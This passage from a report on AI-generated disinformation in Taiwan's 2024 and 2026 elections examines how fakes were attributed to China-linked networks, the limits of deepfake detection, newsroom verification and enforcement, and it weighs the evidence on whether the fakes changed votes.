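ASPI linked a related smear against Lai to a second China-based network, which had posed as Indian citizens. On 7 January, an anonymous user of a hacking forum posted a fake DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. Fake accounts then mentioned the story nearly 20,000 times, including more than 13,000 times on the eve of the vote. ASPI tied these accounts to the network because almost all of those on X had reposted content from an account that Meta had already linked to it. The mistress video made a similar allegation, but that does not show that the same people were responsible.

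The center did not test ASPI's attribution independently. On 7 March 2024 it published a Chinese-language summary of ASPI's findings, *【研究與動態】澳洲智庫ASPI報告揭露 台灣2024總統大選期間的中國假訊息網絡*, by 李 (Li in the English articles). The center's January 2025 retrospective also names Spamouflage, but it cites ASPI and this summary, so the report, the summary and the retrospective all rest on the same evidence.

Microsoft calls the network Storm-1376. Its April 2024 report, *Same targets, new playbooks*, describes AI newscasters made with CapCut in campaigns about Taiwanese officials and adds that Storm-1376 had used such hosts since at least February 2023. The report's source for the Taiwanese videos is the Taipei Times, so it is not a separate confirmation. Microsoft also attributes to the network audio clips, posted on election day, in which a voice like that of Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, endorsed one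 of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. The center had already debunked a letter that circulated under his name.

The Taipei Times' own attribution came from an unnamed Taiwanese national security official. According to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024), the official said the content and its spread "bore the characteristic traits" of an operation by China's Ministry of State Security. The official also mentioned Chinese phrases that people in Taiwan do not normally use. Taiwan's government had an obvious interest in blaming Beijing two days before the vote, and the official published no evidence that others could check. The official and ASPI also point to somewhat different parts of the Chinese state. ASPI, citing internal messages that the US Department of Justice had made public, links Spamouflage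 to Chinese law enforcement, while the Ministry of State Security is an intelligence service.

The document's language supports a mainland origin. Ferenczy and Lau found errors throughout it of a kind that software makes when converting simplified characters, used on the mainland, into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. One simplified character can stand for several traditional ones, and the software sometimes picks the wrong one. Someone therefore probably drafted the text in simplified characters, though people outside China write in them too. Together with the accounts' history, this makes a Chinese operation the most likely explanation for the "secret history". Ferenczy and Lau noticed that Chinese state media, a usual outlet for such material, had not promoted it. By June 2025, nobody had identified Lin Leshu.

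## What effect the fakes had and what the center learned

### How common AI fakes were

Cheap fakes still outnumbered AI fakes in Li's December 2023 survey, although more AI videos appeared on YouTube and Facebook in the last weeks. In a column from that period on its Chinese site, the center mentions several false political videos that it had debunked within a week. Two of them, the Wittman clip and the recording of Lai attacking his own party, used AI.

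Vote-rigging rumors took up more of the center's time. 邱 and colleagues count more than 30 fact-checks of them before, on and after election day. Every type of rumor that the center had warned about on 1 December came back, sometimes in the same words. One video added a new opening about a former police chief to footage from an old video about the recall vote against Kaohsiung's mayor. The old video's argument, that 66 people an hour would have had to enter a polling station, relied on the false assumption that only one person could go in at a time.

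After the vote, a compilation of 28 clips that supposedly showed fraud drew more than a million views. The center's reporters used details in the footage to identify the polling stations in 16 of the clips, then interviewed election commissions, polling staff and observers. In two clips, the supposed secret compartment was the bottom plate of a ballot box. The other 14 showed real mistakes in reading out, recording or adding up votes. Staff or members of the public had noticed them at the time, and the final results were correct, but some of the clips stopped before the correction. The center rated the compilation misleading. Its findings do not cover the 12 clips it could not locate.

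陳 (Summer Chen in English), a former chief editor of the center, recalls an election-night video that supposedly showed ballots hidden at the bottom of a box. The footage was genuine, so a detection tool would not have helped. That night the team could not establish where it came from, and its youngest fact-checker voted against publishing a report. The next day they noticed that the place looked like a primary school, probably in Pingtung County, and used that clue to find the polling station.

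Hung and colleagues report that Taiwan AI Labs examined the 200 videos that coordinated groups on Facebook shared most and suspected that seven of them, or 3.5 percent, were generated automatically. The sample leaves out YouTube and TikTok, where many of the AI videos first appeared, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such videos were in the campaign as a whole.

### Whether they changed opinions

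On 5 January 2024, 陳 wrote that the center's monitoring had found little influence from the AI videos, but most of the "secret history" videos went up over the following days. A year later, 邱 and colleagues also judged that the faked candidate voices had limited influence. Ko had quickly denied the first recording, and the second had Lai attacking his own party, which made no sense. These are good reasons to expect a weak effect, but the article has no audience figures or survey results to confirm it.

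邱 and colleagues count only two faked candidate voices. They do not explain why they leave out the alliance video, which the center had analyzed in 2023. Including it would probably not change their judgment, because YouTube removed it early. They also think AI played a larger part in other rumors, such as the "secret history" and the videos about Xi and the Chinese military.

Hung and colleagues conclude that the "secret history" and the story about Lai's illegitimate child caused no public discussion and did not change the result. They based their study on news reports, official documents, civic groups' publications and interviews, which cannot show how people would have voted without the fakes. Their own account also contradicts the claim that there was no public discussion. They describe how the story about the child spread through online forums, reached the mainstream media, and escalated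 when a KMT legislative candidate and Chiu Yi mentioned it in public.

Austin Wang studied whether a fake video of Lai changed public opinion. The publisher's summary of his study, Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), describes a version of Lai's campaign video *On the Road* with the lips and voice altered so that he seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child. This is another imitation of a candidate missing from the center's count. Accounts on several platforms released the video together on 9 January 2024, four days before the vote. (The summary misprints the year as 2025.) Public interest in the rumor then rose sharply. Wang found no significant effect on opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated Lai lower after that date.

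This is better evidence than the other two assessments, though the video may not have caused the drop. The "secret history" videos and the fake DNA test were circulating in the same days, and supporters of rival parties may become more hostile anyway as an election approaches. The summary does not give the size of the drop. Even if the video caused all of it, it may have lost Lai few votes, because these people already preferred another candidate.

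None of these works measured whether people believed a particular fake or changed their vote because of one. Eve Chiu told the Taipei Times that she thought some people believed the vote-rigging videos, but this was an impression too. The fakes could have had an effect even with low public visibility, because researchers cannot see what people share in private LINE chats, and a rumor can matter to a small group without attracting general attention. Lai's lead of about seven points makes it unlikely that a minor effect decided the presidency. It is harder to rule out that a minor effect decided a close legislative race.

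### What software could and could not settle

The center's main technical lesson was that its fact-checkers could not rely on a detection tool alone for a verdict. At the July 2024 workshop, 陳 said that the tools sometimes gave ambiguous results, as one had with the alliance video. He still found them useful for a first check, which left more time to find decisive evidence. Hsu Chih-chung, the expert who had examined several of the election fakes, added that some forgers deliberately lower the picture quality to defeat detection. He also complained that free tools give a result without a detailed analysis, so users cannot judge how the tool reached it.

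Software had found a close match to Lai's voice in Li Chih-te's workshop example, a supposed recording from May 2024 of Lai criticizing Tsai. But Radio Free Asia's *Did Taiwan’s president complain about his predecessor in a leaked audio?*, the Asia Fact Check Lab's report on what appears to be the same recording, gives a similarity score of 0.674 out of 1 from Hsu's system. Hsu considered this relatively low, though he warned that the file's poor quality could have reduced it. Another tool, Hive, put the probability of AI generation above 90 percent for three parts of the recording, but at 55.9 percent for the fourth.

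The two accounts may describe different software. In any case, a similarity score cannot show that a recording is genuine, because, according to Hsu, real voices and high-quality imitations both usually score 0.85 or more. Paul Liu, an information security expert whom the lab consulted, said that the distortion in the recording suggested a microphone very close to the speaker, which would be odd if someone had recorded Lai secretly. The voice also stayed flat through what should have been an angry speech, and nobody had given a time or place for it. The lab's formal verdict was only "lack of evidence".

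Finding the original footage helped more than software did in checking the alliance and Wittman videos. But this works only if the forger started from existing footage and the fact-checker can find it. In a 2025 interview on the center's website, its education director, Chen (陳), described videos that arrive with a watermark from the Chinese platforms Douyin (China's version of TikTok) or Xiaohongshu. The watermark may belong to someone who only reposted the video, and each new copy can reduce the picture quality. Hsu said in the same interview that generation was improving faster than detection. Older face swaps left traces where the new face met the real picture, but newer software can generate the whole scene. A mouth that blurs or never quite closes can still reveal a poorly made fake.

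Hsu thought fakes of unknown people were the hardest to identify, because there are no genuine pictures to compare them with. Fakes of foreign politicians are also hard to identify. Li noted that most Taiwanese knew too little about Wittman or American politics to spot the flaws in his supposed endorsement.

### Real pictures dismissed as AI

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine material, which gives dishonest people an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". 邱 and colleagues give an example from the American election later in 2024. Some users claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris arriving by plane, but the crowd was real, and a photographer for the European news agency EPA had taken the picture.

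They do not give a comparable case from Taiwan's election. Such a case would be difficult to prove, as the disputed intimate videos of politicians show, because nobody can tell a false denial from a true one without a forensic result. A false denial would also be easier to make than a deepfake, since it requires no software.

### What newsrooms did with disputed material

Hung and colleagues interviewed managers at five Taiwanese news organizations, who disagreed about how much verification was their responsibility. The Public Television Service (PTS) took election information only from candidates, their campaign offices and their official pages. It had too few staff to investigate doubtful material from elsewhere. Radio Taiwan International checked suspect items with the Taiwan FactCheck Center, AI Labs, the Investigation Bureau and the defense ministry.

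The Central News Agency waited for professional fact-checkers to report. If the agency could not verify a scandal video, it did not cover the video until legislators or a major party had taken it up. This keeps the agency from having to judge the video itself, but also lets a politician turn a rumor into news by talking about it.

Formosa Television did not work with the center and doubted that correction did much good. Its managers thought a falsehood had usually shaped opinion by the time a broadcaster could answer it, and that people preferred news that suited their existing views. The managers wanted the government to intervene. TVBS was cautious with the Ko recording, but its website published fabricated opinion polls even though its own polling center had immediately told managers they were fake. The website and the television newsroom worked separately, and the regulator supervised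 only television closely.

Hung and colleagues did not measure how many people saw the center's corrections or changed their minds because of them, so both Formosa Television's doubts and the case for fact-checking remain untested.

### Fakes in large numbers

Events later in 2024 strengthened those doubts. From October, the Taiwan FactCheck Center saw large numbers of deepfakes on Douyin and TikTok that made Taiwanese legislators and television commentators appear to say things they had not said. Most combined real footage with a fake voice, much as the alliance video had. In one, the retired general Yu Pei-chen seemed to promise to surrender if Chinese troops landed. Others showed Yu and the commentator Wang Jui-te accusing each other, while fake versions of other politicians commented on the quarrel.

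The lips and movements often looked wrong, but some people still treated the clips as real. Chinese YouTubers quoted them as genuine remarks, and a spokesperson for a Taiwanese party used one in which Yu appeared to propose draining the sea to stop an invasion. The center could not tell whether these users knew the clips were fake. Hsu thought fact-checkers could deal with a single polished fake quickly, but that debunking would have limited effect against so many crude ones. Some people would share a clip because they agreed with it, without watching to the end or caring whether it was real.

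During Taiwan's 2025 recall campaign, a manipulated video showed Tsai endorsing the recall vote. It received thousands of interactions, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign*. This machine-written summary suggests a possible link to China but gives no evidence for it.

Other AI videos flattered Taiwan. In *Artificial Applause*, Li describes more than a dozen YouTube channels that began posting them after December 2024. In one video, an AI-generated young woman who claimed to be from Shenzhen praised Taiwan's freedom and kindness. It received more than 440,000 views, and the Taiwanese channel SETN and the overseas broadcaster New Tang Dynasty reported it as real. Another showed an invented European Union official, "Jacob van der Linden", predicting that Taiwan would join the United Nations. That video included real UN footage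 from a commemoration of the genocide in Rwanda. Li could not determine the makers' intent, but advertising income is a plausible motive. Unfamiliarity with foreigners does not fully explain why such fakes succeed, because Taiwanese journalists should have been well placed to question a story about visitors to their own country.

The older methods still worked on simpler material. In May 2026, Hsu Yun-kai, a reporter whose work the center had published before, examined a video in which a narrator claimed that Donald Trump had called Lai an idiot at a summit with Xi. The video included no recording of Trump to test. Hsu checked the American and Chinese records of the meeting and Trump's later remarks about Taiwan, and found no such remark. Hsu traced the video to a TikTok post from 18 May.

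### The 2026 local elections

AI fakes had become numerous by the local elections of 28 November 2026. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarizes an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter. The two outlets found more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP, with tens of millions of views since May 2025, over half of them in the four months before the vote. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs.

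The government gave Meta a higher count, saying that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI videos, which received 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story. Officials also reported nearly 2,700 suspicious accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Meta removed those accounts but said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor measure of influence. But a later Doublethink Lab study of a different selection, 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts, found that their posts drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

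The investigators linked the BBC videos to China partly through accounts associated with a Chinese company, Borderless, and simplified characters in posts by supposedly Taiwanese users. Wang's team found more direct evidence of targeting in a separate case. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained part of an AI prompt, with instructions to rewrite the article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the editing history.

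The DPP nevertheless regained Taichung and increased its total to ten mayors and county chiefs, while the KMT won eleven and kept Taipei. As in 2024, the result cannot show what effect the fakes had. Views and interactions measure exposure better than the number of accounts does, but they do not show how many viewers were Taiwanese voters or how many believed what they saw.

### Enforcement and the law

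In February 2024 Li warned that the authorities would struggle to find the people behind election fakes and to prove that they had meant to influence the vote. The first problem arose in the 2026 campaign. When reporters asked whether the false material came from China, a senior police official said it was hard to tell because the people responsible used virtual private networks to hide their locations (Chew, 2026, *Tackling doubt and distrust*).

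The police could still find suspects within Taiwan. They handled 316 cases of election disinformation and referred 249 people for further action, according to *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026). They also identified 21 deepfakes, 13 of which involved the election law. These figures are much smaller than the counts of AI videos online, perhaps because one police case can involve many copies. A referral is also not a conviction. After the 2024 vote, the influencer Alisasa was taken to court over a post questioning the count, and the court decided against a penalty.

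Removal can be much faster than the election law requires. In November 2026, Shen's campaign used a government website for election deepfakes to report a recording that imitated his voice. Meta took it down 73 minutes later, the campaign said in 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). The 73 minutes exclude any time the recording was online before the campaign reported it.

When Li wrote in 2024, Taiwan had no general rules on AI-generated content, only guidelines for government agencies, and a basic AI law was still in draft. The legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025, but the act mainly sets out policy principles. The procedure for removing deepfakes of candidates remains in the election laws, which as of December 2026 did not cover false text or still images. Platforms decided under their own rules whether to remove such content, and the interior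 ministry said it would work on a mechanism for taking it down.
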